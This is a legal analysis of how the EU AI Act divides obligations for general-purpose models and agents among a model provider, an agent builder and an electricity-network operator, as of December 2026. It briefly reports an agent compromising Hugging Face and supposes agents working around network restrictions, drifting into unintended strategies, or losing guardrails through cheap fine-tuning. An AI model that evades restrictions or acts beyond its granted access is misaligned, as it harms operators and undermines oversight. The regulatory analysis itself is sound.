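# Model-level and system-level obligations for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act

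## Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024, and its provisions have been taking effect in stages since February 2025. In July 2026 the two institutions amended it with a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of the Act's obligations and added new prohibitions. The Act applies to any company that supplies AI in the Union, wherever the company is based, so it covers American developers with European customers.

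The Act regulates AI at two levels, the model and the system. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. A system is the working product around the model, with an interface and users. The Act's first article, on its subject matter, lists rules for AI systems separately from rules for general-purpose AI models, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

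Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which it sorts by use. Article 5 prohibits some uses, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk uses are allowed, but the companies involved must meet a long set of requirements. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Chatbots and generators of synthetic images are subject to transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or its products. A system can fall into more than one of these categories. If it falls into none, its provider and users have little to do under the Act beyond supporting AI literacy among their staff, which Article 4 requires of all providers and users.

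Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55.

Sorting AI by capability and sorting it by use are fairly easy to combine when a model only answers questions. Combining them is harder for agents, which are AI systems in which a model takes actions over several steps through tools. Tools are software or equipment outside the model that it can call, such as a browser or a command line. The damage an agent can do depends partly on the model's abilities and partly on what someone has connected to it.

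### Three companies and one agent

Suppose Company A develops a very capable language model and sells access to it through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Company B builds a software maintenance agent on A's model. B writes the scaffold, the software that prompts the model, gives it a memory, runs its tool calls and feeds back the results. B also equips the agent with a command line and access to code repositories. Company C, which operates an electricity network, buys B's agent, gives it login credentials for some of C's servers and has it work on the software that runs there.

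When an engineer at C reports a fault, the scaffold passes the report to A's model. The model proposes a command, the scaffold executes it on C's server and returns the output, and the model reads the output and proposes the next command. This repeats until the agent fixes the fault or stops without fixing it. A's model produces only text, so it needs the command line from B and the credentials from C to do this work.

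Article 3 of the Act defines the terms needed to classify the three companies. The Omnibus did not change the relevant definitions, which have the same wording in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy that predates the amendment, and in Osborne Clarke's version.

An *AI system* (Article 3(1)) is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". B's agent easily meets this definition. The Act doesn't define agents and arguably doesn't need to for this purpose, though what to do about them is still under discussion. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, discussed agents as a possible work stream at its meeting of 16 November 2026.

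A *general-purpose AI model* (Article 3(63)) is an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies whether the provider offers the model through an API or as a public download. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 3 does not define "AI model", which leaves room for dispute over where a model ends.

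A *general-purpose AI system* (Article 3(66)) is a system built on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. A chat assistant is the obvious example. It is less clear whether B's agent qualifies. B sells it for one purpose, but the definition depends on what the system can do, and an agent with a command line and a general-purpose model can do much more than maintain software.

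A *provider* (Article 3(3)) is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. A and B are therefore both providers, though of different things. "Model provider" will mean a company in A's position.

An *integrator* is a company, such as B, that builds a model into an AI system. The Act's term is "downstream provider" (Article 3(68)). The definition includes companies that integrate their own models, so A would also become an integrator if it sold its own agent.

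A *deployer* (Article 3(4)) is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. C is the deployer of B's agent. The definition refers only to systems, so a model has no deployer under the Act.

The Act defines *systemic risk* (Article 3(65)) in terms of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A systemic risk is specific to those capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain", the line of companies from the model's developer to its final user. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, public security or fundamental rights. A mistake by the agent that hits only C's servers could be very serious for C without being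 a systemic risk in this sense. A skill at breaking into computer networks, which every product built on A's model may inherit, comes much closer to the definition.

### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces both articles from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus amendments.

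Suppose that A's model is over that line. Under Article 55(1) A must then do four things, in addition to what every model provider has to do:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) work out which systemic risks the model could pose to the Union and where they come from, and reduce them, whether they arise from its development, its release on the market or its use;
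- (c) keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, and where appropriate to national authorities;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

All four duties fall on the model provider, but some extend beyond the model. Point (a) requires evaluation of the model itself. The risk assessment under point (b) also covers risks from the model's use, and most use happens inside systems, some of which A will never have seen. Point (c) uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* with grave results, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is debatable how much testing of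 tools and surrounding software this wording requires.

Few companies are in A's position. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that model providers can use to show that they comply. In an accompanying statement, the independent experts who chaired the chapter's drafting wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would come under the systemic-risk obligations. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of systemic-risk models, though newer models have since overtaken all three.

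The figure is a drafting assumption, and the chairs worried that it would not hold. They based it on the definition of systemic risk, which ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. But the computing threshold is fixed, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. The number of companies would be smaller. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and make clear that it would enforce the obligations only for risks at the frontier. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

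The Commission should know how many systemic-risk models there are, since providers must notify the AI Office of them. Outsiders can get some idea of which providers are involved from the Code's signatories. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them, while Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta signed nothing. The list is only a rough guide to which providers Article 55 covers, because any provider of general-purpose AI models can sign the Code. Meta is still bound by the Act. If a provider of a systemic-risk model neither adheres to the Code nor follows a European harmonised standard, Article 55(2) requires it to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

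So the duty to evaluate rests on perhaps a dozen companies, while any company can be in the position of B or C. B's agent has tools and access that A's model lacks on its own. Who must test the combination? A has the expertise and the legal duty to evaluate, but it may not know what B has connected to its model or which servers C has opened to the agent. B knows the tools, but Article 55 does not bind it, and its other obligations under the Act depend on the use for which it sells the agent. C knows its own network best but probably knows least about what the model can do with a command line.

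The Code's drafters saw the difficulty. Their chapter applies only to model providers, but under its recitals these providers should take into account reasonably foreseeable software surrounding their models. The question has also become less hypothetical since the Parliament and the Council adopted the Act. Soares reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American AI development platform.

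### The calendar in December 2026

Not all of the duties of A, B and C apply yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the timetable in Articles 111 and 113 from the consolidated text. The two dates for high-risk systems come from the amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
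| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V, including Article 55, for models that reach the market from then on |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce Chapter V, with fines; transparency duties for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
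| 2 August 2027 | Chapter V for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts |

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the same three August dates for model providers. The duties applied from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine providers and expected them to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began, and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions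 on Article 55. The Office has also opened a reporting channel that downstream providers like B could use. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. According to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises, it wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

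In December 2026, A is under duties that the Commission can enforce with fines, provided its model reached the market after 2 August 2025. An older model has until August 2027. If B's agent counts as high-risk because of its role in C's network, the corresponding duties of B and C are still a year away. They could apply even later, because under Article 111(2) a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. B could therefore sell its agent in 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. That may be difficult, since B will probably want to replace the underlying model every few months, but Article 111 does not settle whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change.

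## Where the model ends and the system begins

Article 55 binds Company A because A provides a model, so the extent of A's duties depends partly on where that model ends. Article 3 does not define "AI model", so lawyers who explain the Act have to borrow a definition. Lee and Chaudhry's *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2024) uses IBM's, which describes a model as a program trained on data to recognise patterns or make decisions without further human intervention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address related questions, such as when a model counts as general-purpose. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's earlier draft proposed a training compute threshold for deciding this, with 10^22 floating-point operations as an example. Such a threshold helps to classify models,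 but it does not determine whether a search tool or a safety filter is part of one.

### The component test in recital 97

Recital 97 is the Act's best guide to the boundary between a model and a system. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no obligations by themselves. According to recital 97 (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*), models are essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own. A model becomes a system through "the addition of further components, such as for example a user interface".

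The test is easy to apply at the extremes. A file of weights is a model, while B's agent is a system because B has added a scaffold, a command line and a way for engineers at C to report faults. A's API is harder to classify.

An API is an interface, but the recital lists APIs alongside libraries, downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market, so an API alone can't turn a model into a system. The drafters presumably meant to distinguish interfaces for software from interfaces for people. Article 3(1) doesn't make that distinction, and a model running on A's servers seems to fit the article's definition of a system.

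Now suppose A extends its API so that customers can switch on web search, code execution and a memory that lasts between requests. B sends a single request. On A's servers, the model generates a search query, A's software runs it and returns the results, the model writes some code, and another of A's programs executes it. After perhaps ten such rounds, B receives one answer. A's price list describes this product as a model, but the product now runs the kind of loop that B's scaffold used to run, and the search engine, the code runner and the memory store are all further components in the ordinary sense of those words.

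If adding any component turns a model into an AI system, A has been selling a system since it introduced the first of these options. If only a user interface for people does so, A still sells only a model, whatever else runs behind the API. That narrower reading has odd results, though. B's agent might start work whenever C's monitoring software files a fault report and never show anyone a screen, but few people would call it a bare model for that reason.

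Adding a search tool would not release A from Article 55, because under recital 97 the rules for general-purpose AI models continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. A would also become a system provider. The system rules that apply would depend on what A intends the product for, and few of them may apply to a general-purpose API.

B has more at stake. A must give the companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If the code runner is part of the model, B can reasonably expect to learn how A isolates it from the internet and from other customers' data. If it is a separate component, A can argue that it owes B information only about the model. The list of required documentation that Lee and Chaudhry reproduce doesn't resolve this. It includes the tools needed to integrate the model into systems and, for systemic-risk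 models, a description of the system architecture where applicable. This suggests that the legislators didn't expect a model provider's product to be only a model.

### A line based on trained parameters

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) first collected existing definitions to try to settle the boundary between model and system. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After removing duplicates and papers on particular fields such as medicine, they screened the remaining 896 papers and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents published up to October 2025, mainly from the EU, the United States and China.

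One review found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the model definitions explained a model only as part of a system, or covered only a subtype, as the Act does with general-purpose models. The counts are rough because some definitions turned up in both searches, many paraphrase each other, and the academic search covered only English. Still, the imbalance is large, and it fits the history of the Act, which the Commission first proposed in 2021 as a law about systems.

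Sun and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the OECD, whose definition of an AI system the EU largely adopted. A 2019 OECD report defined a model as a representation of the system's environment, with a separate "operational logic" that turned inputs into recommendations or decisions. In 2022 the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model", and by 2024 the term covered almost any function from inputs to outputs. The OECD expressly left liability and responsibility out of its definition, but the Act uses closely related terms to determine each company's obligations.

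For AI based on neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose defining a model narrowly as trained parameters and their architecture, where architecture means the exact computation that turns parameters and input into output. A system would consist of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

The paper draws this line by applying the OECD's 2024 description to the parts of a language-model product. It derives three criteria: a part belongs to the model if the system needs it to make inferences, it changes during training, and it usually stays fixed after deployment. The paper then reduces these to two, requiring that the part be a component of the system and consist of trained parameters. Architecture doesn't consist of trained parameters, so the paper adds it separately, because parameters can't compute anything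 without it. It counts several trained parts as one model if they produce one result together and have no use apart.

An engineer can check this line, and it doesn't change when companies repackage their products, whereas the companies' own labels do. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still calls its document on Gemini 3 Pro a model card, although it covers product-level safety filtering. A's extended API includes search, code execution and memory, which are system components, so A provides a system. A also remains a model provider because the package contains a model, whatever A calls it.

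This line between model and system has no legal force. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Commission could adopt it in updated guidelines without an amendment to the Act. That seems right, since the line fits recital 97 better than it fits the way companies talk about models and systems.

### Company B's agent, part by part

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses a looser notion of a model. Its glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and adds that one model may have many versions, including versions fine-tuned for different purposes, with access to different tools, or with different safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. When signatories compare models with each other, "model"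 refers to a single version.

The Code still treats tools as separate from the model. Its list of model capabilities includes the use of tools, with the example of hardware or software "that is not part of the model itself". A command line is therefore outside the model, but access to one distinguishes one version of the model from another. The definitions in Article 3 also override the glossary wherever the two conflict, but Article 3(63) is so general that a clear conflict is hard to construct.

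If A offers its model with built-in search, that is plainly a version of A's model. It is less clear whether B's agent is also a version of A's model because B gave it a command line. The glossary doesn't specify who must provide the access, and it defines "use" of a model to include use by other actors. But the Code calls for A to describe the versions that are on the market or in use, and A could hardly do that for every configuration its customers build. The Code's documentation duties on integration into systems call for a description only insofar as the signatory is aware of the facts. The text allows either reading, but the more natural one is that B's agent is an integration of the model, not another version of it.

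The table shows where each part of the agent falls. An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that a company attaches to a finished model. Retrieval means looking up documents and placing them in the model's input.

| Part of the agent | Sun and colleagues | The Act's text | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model | Model | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Model | Model, possibly a new one (recital 97) | Distinguishes a version of the same model |
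| System prompt | Outside the model; part of the system if stored in its configuration | No mention | Information given to the model; A must report its own system prompt to the AI Office |
| Safety filters | System, with doubts about filters that contain trained parameters | No mention; arguably a further component | A safeguard; different safeguards make different versions |
| Retrieval | System | Further component | Not in the glossary; a search tool would count as tool access |
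| Tool-calling loop | System | Further component | Tool access distinguishes versions; the tools stay outside |
| Memory | System | Further component | Not in the glossary |
| Permissions | Not discussed; on their definition, system configuration | No mention | Access to tools and physical systems, and the degree of human oversight, are possible sources of systemic risk |

The entries in the column on the Act are mostly inferences from recital 97, because the Act's articles don't discuss prompts, filters or memory as parts of a model or a system. There is no disagreement about the weights, and A owes all the Article 55 duties for them.

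The *adapter* is harder to handle than its place in the table suggests, because the duties depend on who trains it. If A trains it, A's existing duties cover it. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat the original provider's developments after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life cycle. If B instead trains an adapter on C's maintenance records, B has changed the model but becomes a model provider only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is a third of the original training compute, as Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains, and an adapter needs a tiny fraction of that. There may then be no one who has to evaluate the model under Article 55 in its adapted form, even though everyone agrees that the adapter belongs on the model side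 of the line.

Small changes of this kind can have large effects. Sun and colleagues point out that fine-tuning with very little compute can remove a model's safety guardrails. The Code covers part of the gap by calling for A's safeguards to be sufficiently robust against fine-tuning attacks. These safeguards protect against B's adapter only if A anticipated something like it.

Both A and B may write a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. A's prompt goes into the Model Report, the account of a model's risks and safeguards that signatories give the AI Office. B is responsible for its own prompt as provider of the system. A criminal case from Shanghai, which Sun and colleagues discuss, illustrates that a prompt can be good evidence of who shaped a system's behaviour. In September 2025 a court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot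 built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the ability to write such material was inherent in the model. The court considered their work around the model, including their changes to the system prompt and their configuration of the safety constraints, and held them responsible. The case arose under Chinese criminal law and does not indicate how an EU authority would read the AI Act.

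Sun and colleagues are not quite consistent about *safety filters*. A filter can be a fixed list of forbidden words or a trained classifier with its own parameters. In their table of components, the trained kind may count as part of the model, but they later describe filters and guardrails as system-level components without that exception. Their own rule for counting models could resolve the inconsistency by treating a classifier that works by itself as a separate model inside the system, rather than as part of A's language model.

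A's duties hardly depend on whether its filters count as part of the model or the system. Article 55(1)(b) requires A to reduce systemic risks, and the Code lists filtering inputs and outputs as one way to do so. If B adds its own filter and later switches it off, Article 55 imposes no obligations on B.

There is broad agreement that retrieval, the tool-calling loop and memory belong to the system. Whoever runs them provides them, either B as part of its agent or A behind its API. Whether A must evaluate its model with such tools even when B runs them depends on the scope of Article 55, not on the boundary between model and system.

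Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system. The agent's command line runs on C's servers, and it would be strange if B became the provider of a system that included C's electricity network. The word "environment" in their definition of a system helps. The software B ships to issue commands and read the results is an interface, and C's servers are the environment it acts on. A commercial search service that B rents from a fourth company is a harder case. B chose it, so it seems fair for B to answer for how the agent uses it, but B can't inspect it.

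*Permissions*, which fit the scheme least well, have the most effect on the damage the agent could do in the example. C decides which servers the agent may enter and whether an engineer must approve its commands, without changing A's model or, possibly, any of B's code. The Code treats access to critical infrastructure and the level of human oversight as possible sources of systemic risk, so A has to consider them in general terms. But C, which sets the permissions, is a deployer and has very few obligations under the Act unless the agent is high-risk or falls under one of the Act's other system rules. Moving the line between model and system would not change this, since only systems have deployers.

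### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act, states that agents are not a separate legal category. According to the Commission, an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model and will itself be an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The Commission cites recital 97 for treating an interface as a system component. It considers the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models sufficient to cover agents, so the rules for both apply.

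At the system level, the Commission points to the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, the transparency duties for agents that interact with people or generate content, and the high-risk requirements once they take effect. At the model level, it points to the risk management duties for systemic-risk models, which include considering a model's autonomy and its use in agents. The Commission describes all of this as "preliminary" and has put out a tender for technical help that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

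The Commission's answer confirms that A owes the duties for the model and B owes those for the system, and neither can argue that the Act doesn't cover agents. If A sells an agent built on its own model, it owes both sets of duties, since recital 97 adds those for the system to those for the model. When A provides the model and B the system, each owes only its own set, and the Commission's answer doesn't explain who must examine the model and the system in combination.

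The answer also does not cover the extended API. By relying on interfaces, the Commission repeats the weakest part of the recital 97 test. It is hard to tell whether a model that searches the web and runs code on A's servers, but returns its output only to B's software, counts as having "some form of interface". If it does, A already sells an AI system, and possibly an agent, to every customer who turns those options on.

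Agents that use other agents raise a similar problem. Suppose B's agent hands code checking to an agent from a fourth company, D. Under the Code, access to tools includes access to other AI models and systems, so D's agent is a tool for A's model. It is also an AI system with its own provider. D keeps a system provider's obligations if its agent remains a separate system inside B's product, but B is responsible for the whole if the agent becomes just a part of that product. Sun and colleagues allow for systems within systems, which would permit both, but the Commission says only that the relation between "AI agents" and "agentic AI", a term some people use for combinations of agents, is still evolving.

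The Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a systemic-risk model. A feature that depends on software outside the model, as Sun and colleagues draw the line, can therefore help bring the model's provider under Article 55. The Commission doesn't explain whether it would count only the tools that A supplies or also those that customers like B commonly connect. This could matter to a smaller developer whose model is unremarkable in a chat window but very effective with a good scaffold.

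Sun and colleagues suggest, as Chin and Holtman did earlier, that in such cases the provider should state in advance, in its documentation, exactly what it considers part of its model. Companies along the value chain could then divide responsibilities by contract, as long as an identifiable company bears each obligation. This would be an improvement for A and B, because B would at least know whether A considers itself responsible for the code runner. But A would be drawing the line that limits its own duties, and would have good reason to draw it tightly around the weights. A contract also can't remove A's duties towards the AI Office or give B a duty under Article 55. Sun and colleagues also recommend that where a technically sound definition of a model is too narrow for the law's purpose, legislators should openly extend the law's scope rather than redefine "model".

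## How far Article 55 reaches a model's tools and integrations

Article 55 may already cover some of the wider scope that Sun and colleagues recommend. Its duties fall on the provider of a model, but they can concern things outside the model, just as a tyre manufacturer has to consider the cars that will use its tyres.

How much Company A has to consider B's command line depends on Article 55(1)(a), on evaluation, and Article 55(1)(b), on risk. Lawyers can read both in more than one way. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says that many of the law's most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

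### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, A must test its own model and deal with the dangers inherent in it, and customers are responsible for anything they attach to it.

The wording of point (a) supports this. It requires "model evaluation", including "adversarial testing of the model", according to *Art. 51 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of Chapter V and the related recitals. Point (a) also mentions "tools", but these are the testers' instruments, not the browsers and command lines that an agent calls. Article 53 requires A to inform companies that intend to integrate its model into AI systems. If the drafters had also wanted A to test those systems, they could have said so in Article 55.

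The definition of systemic risk also supports the narrow reading, because a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities and a command line is not a capability of the model. If B's agent wrecks a server because someone gave it an administrator's password, a defender of the narrow reading would attribute the damage to that access rather than to the model's capabilities.

The Act also has a separate set of rules for systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the model-level and system-level obligations as conceptually distinct and independent. A company that provides both a model and an agent must meet both sets, but the paper does not suggest that either set grows as a result. The means of compliance are also separate. The Code of Practice covers matters such as training data, copyright and model safety testing, while the European standards for high-risk systems will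 cover human oversight, robustness and data governance.

Article 53 connects the model and system levels by requiring A to give B the documentation B needs to meet its own obligations. This suggests that legislators expected B, not A, to examine the finished product.

There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading, since A may have thousands of customers whose scaffolds it can't see. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt accept in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular combination of architecture, tools and environment. A company that faces fines should be able to work out in advance what it has to test. If A's duty followed the model everywhere, A would also have to evaluate many ordinary agents that the legislators chose to leave almost unregulated.

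### The broad reading

The broad reading starts from point (b), which extends A's duty to systemic risks, "including their sources", that come from using the model as well as from developing it or placing it on the market.

The word "use" in Article 55(1)(b) has to add something. Only systems have deployers under the Act, and hardly anyone uses bare weights, so the use of a model has to mean its use inside systems, most of which other companies build. If point (b) covered only the model itself, as the narrow reading holds, "use" would add almost nothing to "placing on the market", and defenders of that reading have no obvious reply.

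According to Recital 110, systemic risks depend on, among other things, "the level of autonomy of the model, its access to tools", how the provider releases it and whether its guardrails can be removed. Among the dangers that international bodies have identified, the recital lists the effects of interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. An agent with command-line access to an electricity network's servers comes very close to that description.

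Tools also matter when the Commission designates individual models as systemic-risk models. Under recital 111, it should consider factors such as the size of the training data set, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy, and the tools the model has access to. The Commission considers that autonomy and tool use can be decisive under point (e) of Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for these decisions. It would be odd to ignore tools in the evaluation that Article 55 requires when they can bring a provider under that article.

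This argument is weaker than it looks, because a criterion for deciding who has a duty does not settle what the duty involves. The number of users is also a criterion, but that does not mean A must evaluate the users.

Recital 114 again gives the broad reading only limited support. Under the recital, the duties apply whether the provider supplies the model on its own or embedded in an AI system or a product. That passage is probably meant to stop A from escaping Article 55 by selling its model only inside A's own agent. The recital also calls on providers to assess risks continuously, monitor their models after release and cooperate with relevant actors along the value chain. But it binds only A, if it binds anyone, so B can leave A's questionnaire unanswered without infringing Article 55, although A could make answers a condition of API access.

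Recitals create no obligations, so two provisions in the articles themselves give the broad reading stronger support. Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, to aim for codes of practice that cover the Article 55 obligations, including the ways in which systemic risks may "emerge and materialise along the AI value chain". Under Article 54, the representative that a non-European provider must appoint in the Union has to cooperate with the authorities on the model, including when others have integrated it into AI systems. Both provisions would be hard to explain if a provider's responsibility ended as soon as a customer started building on its model.

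### Testing the model and assessing its use

The two readings draw mainly on different points of Article 55(1), and separating them resolves much of the disagreement. Point (a) is about evaluating the model, while point (b) covers risks from the model's use, wherever that use takes place. Evaluating a model means running tests on it, but A can also assess risks using incident reports, information from customers and reasoning about how things could go wrong. A can therefore have a duty to assess what agents built on its model might do to electricity networks without having a duty to test B's agent.

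Even point (a) favours the broad reading on whether A must give its own model tools when testing it, because the testing has to reflect the state of the art and serve to identify systemic risks. If the risk is that the model can break into computer networks, a test in which it can only describe an attack is poor evidence of whether it could carry one out. A better test would give the model a command line, which is part of the testers' equipment, and A's model would remain the thing under test. However, A would have chosen or built the scaffold used in the test, and the results might not carry over to B's scaffold.

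The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) takes a similar position. Under its recitals, AI systems are outside its scope, but signatories should consider foreseeable surrounding software, the system's architecture, and the computing power on which the model will run.

Foreseeability is also part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A doesn't have to imagine every product that someone might build. But because the definition includes actual effects, once agents like B's have caused harm of the relevant kind, A can no longer leave that harm out of its assessment as unforeseeable.

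In the example, A should test its model with a command line and the kind of memory that customers commonly add. It should consider what such an agent could do inside critical infrastructure and revise its view when it learns of new uses. It doesn't need to audit B's code or know which of C's servers the agent can enter. If B tells A that the model has started to work around restrictions on C's network, A has to take that into account.

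Point (b) also requires A to mitigate the risks, which is harder than assessing them. A can retrain the model, restrict who gets access, watch for suspicious requests or cut B off, but it can't put an approval step into B's scaffold. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out in relation to misuse, model providers have far more leverage than deployers because they decide when to release a capability, who gets it and which safeguards come with it. It seems reasonable to expect A to do what lies within its control, including through its contracts. Article 55 does not state this limit explicitly, but it would be odd for the Commission to enforce a duty that A cannot fulfil.

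The Commission's published answer on agents fits this middle position. In it, the Commission cites passages of the Code as putting into practice the duty to consider a model's autonomy and its use in agents. A voluntary code can't create legal duties, so the Commission must think that Article 55 already covered agentic use. Its views on agents are preliminary, though, and even its formal guidelines for model providers are, by its own account, not legally binding. If a provider contested a fine, the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

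Gardhouse and colleagues also take a broad view. They regard the duties of systemic-risk model providers as the Act's most significant response to agents that perform badly or pursue a goal in ways their users didn't intend. A provider might have to give an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and observe whether it starts to take unintended actions as conditions change. They are less confident about mitigation, because filters and refusals suit a model that receives one harmful request but help much less with an agent that drifts into a bad strategy over several days.

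How much a provider must do about foreseeable integrations is still unsettled. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) lists this first among the questions on which the AI Office should issue guidance. A company that tests its model with a simple scaffold of its own and one that reproduces the best agents on the market could both claim to have considered foreseeable integration, even though their tests may give quite different results for the same model.

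### Most agent failures are not systemic risks

Points (a) and (b) of Article 55(1) concern systemic risks, however far the article reaches into a model's tools and integrations. An agent can therefore do serious damage that the model's provider had no duty under either point to look for.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) breaks the definition of systemic risk into three elements: significance, specificity to high-impact capabilities, and the ability to spread at scale across the value chain. It discusses the required impact on the Union market separately, and supports a broad interpretation under which harm to fundamental rights counts even where the commercial effects are diffuse. That choice of interpretation matters little here, because a wrecked server or a power cut has a clear enough economic effect.

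The meaning of "specific" matters much more. On the narrowest reading, a risk is specific only if its whole category, such as help with cyberattacks, exists only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would then qualify, because older models can also give attackers some help. On the broadest reading, a risk is specific if it comes from any capability that advanced models have, even if weaker models share it. Ordinary text generation would then be enough, so large-scale discrimination or false information could count. The paper supports a more open definition of this sort, but concludes that the current law requires a comparison of risk levels, under which a risk is specific if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with others.

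This interpretation fits the Act best. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities, and Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if writing fluent text were enough. It also answers the argument about the administrator's password. If a strong model can do far more damage than a weak one with the same password and command line, the difference comes from its capabilities, even though neither model could have done anything without the password. A risk that depends on tools can therefore still be the model provider's responsibility, provided that the models are compared with the same tools.

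The paper warns of a "moving target", because models lose their systemic-risk classification when better ones appear, even though they remain just as dangerous. The same could happen to a particular risk. Once cheap models are as good at breaking into networks as the best ones, that risk would no longer be specific to the frontier, but the networks would be no safer.

#### Four cases

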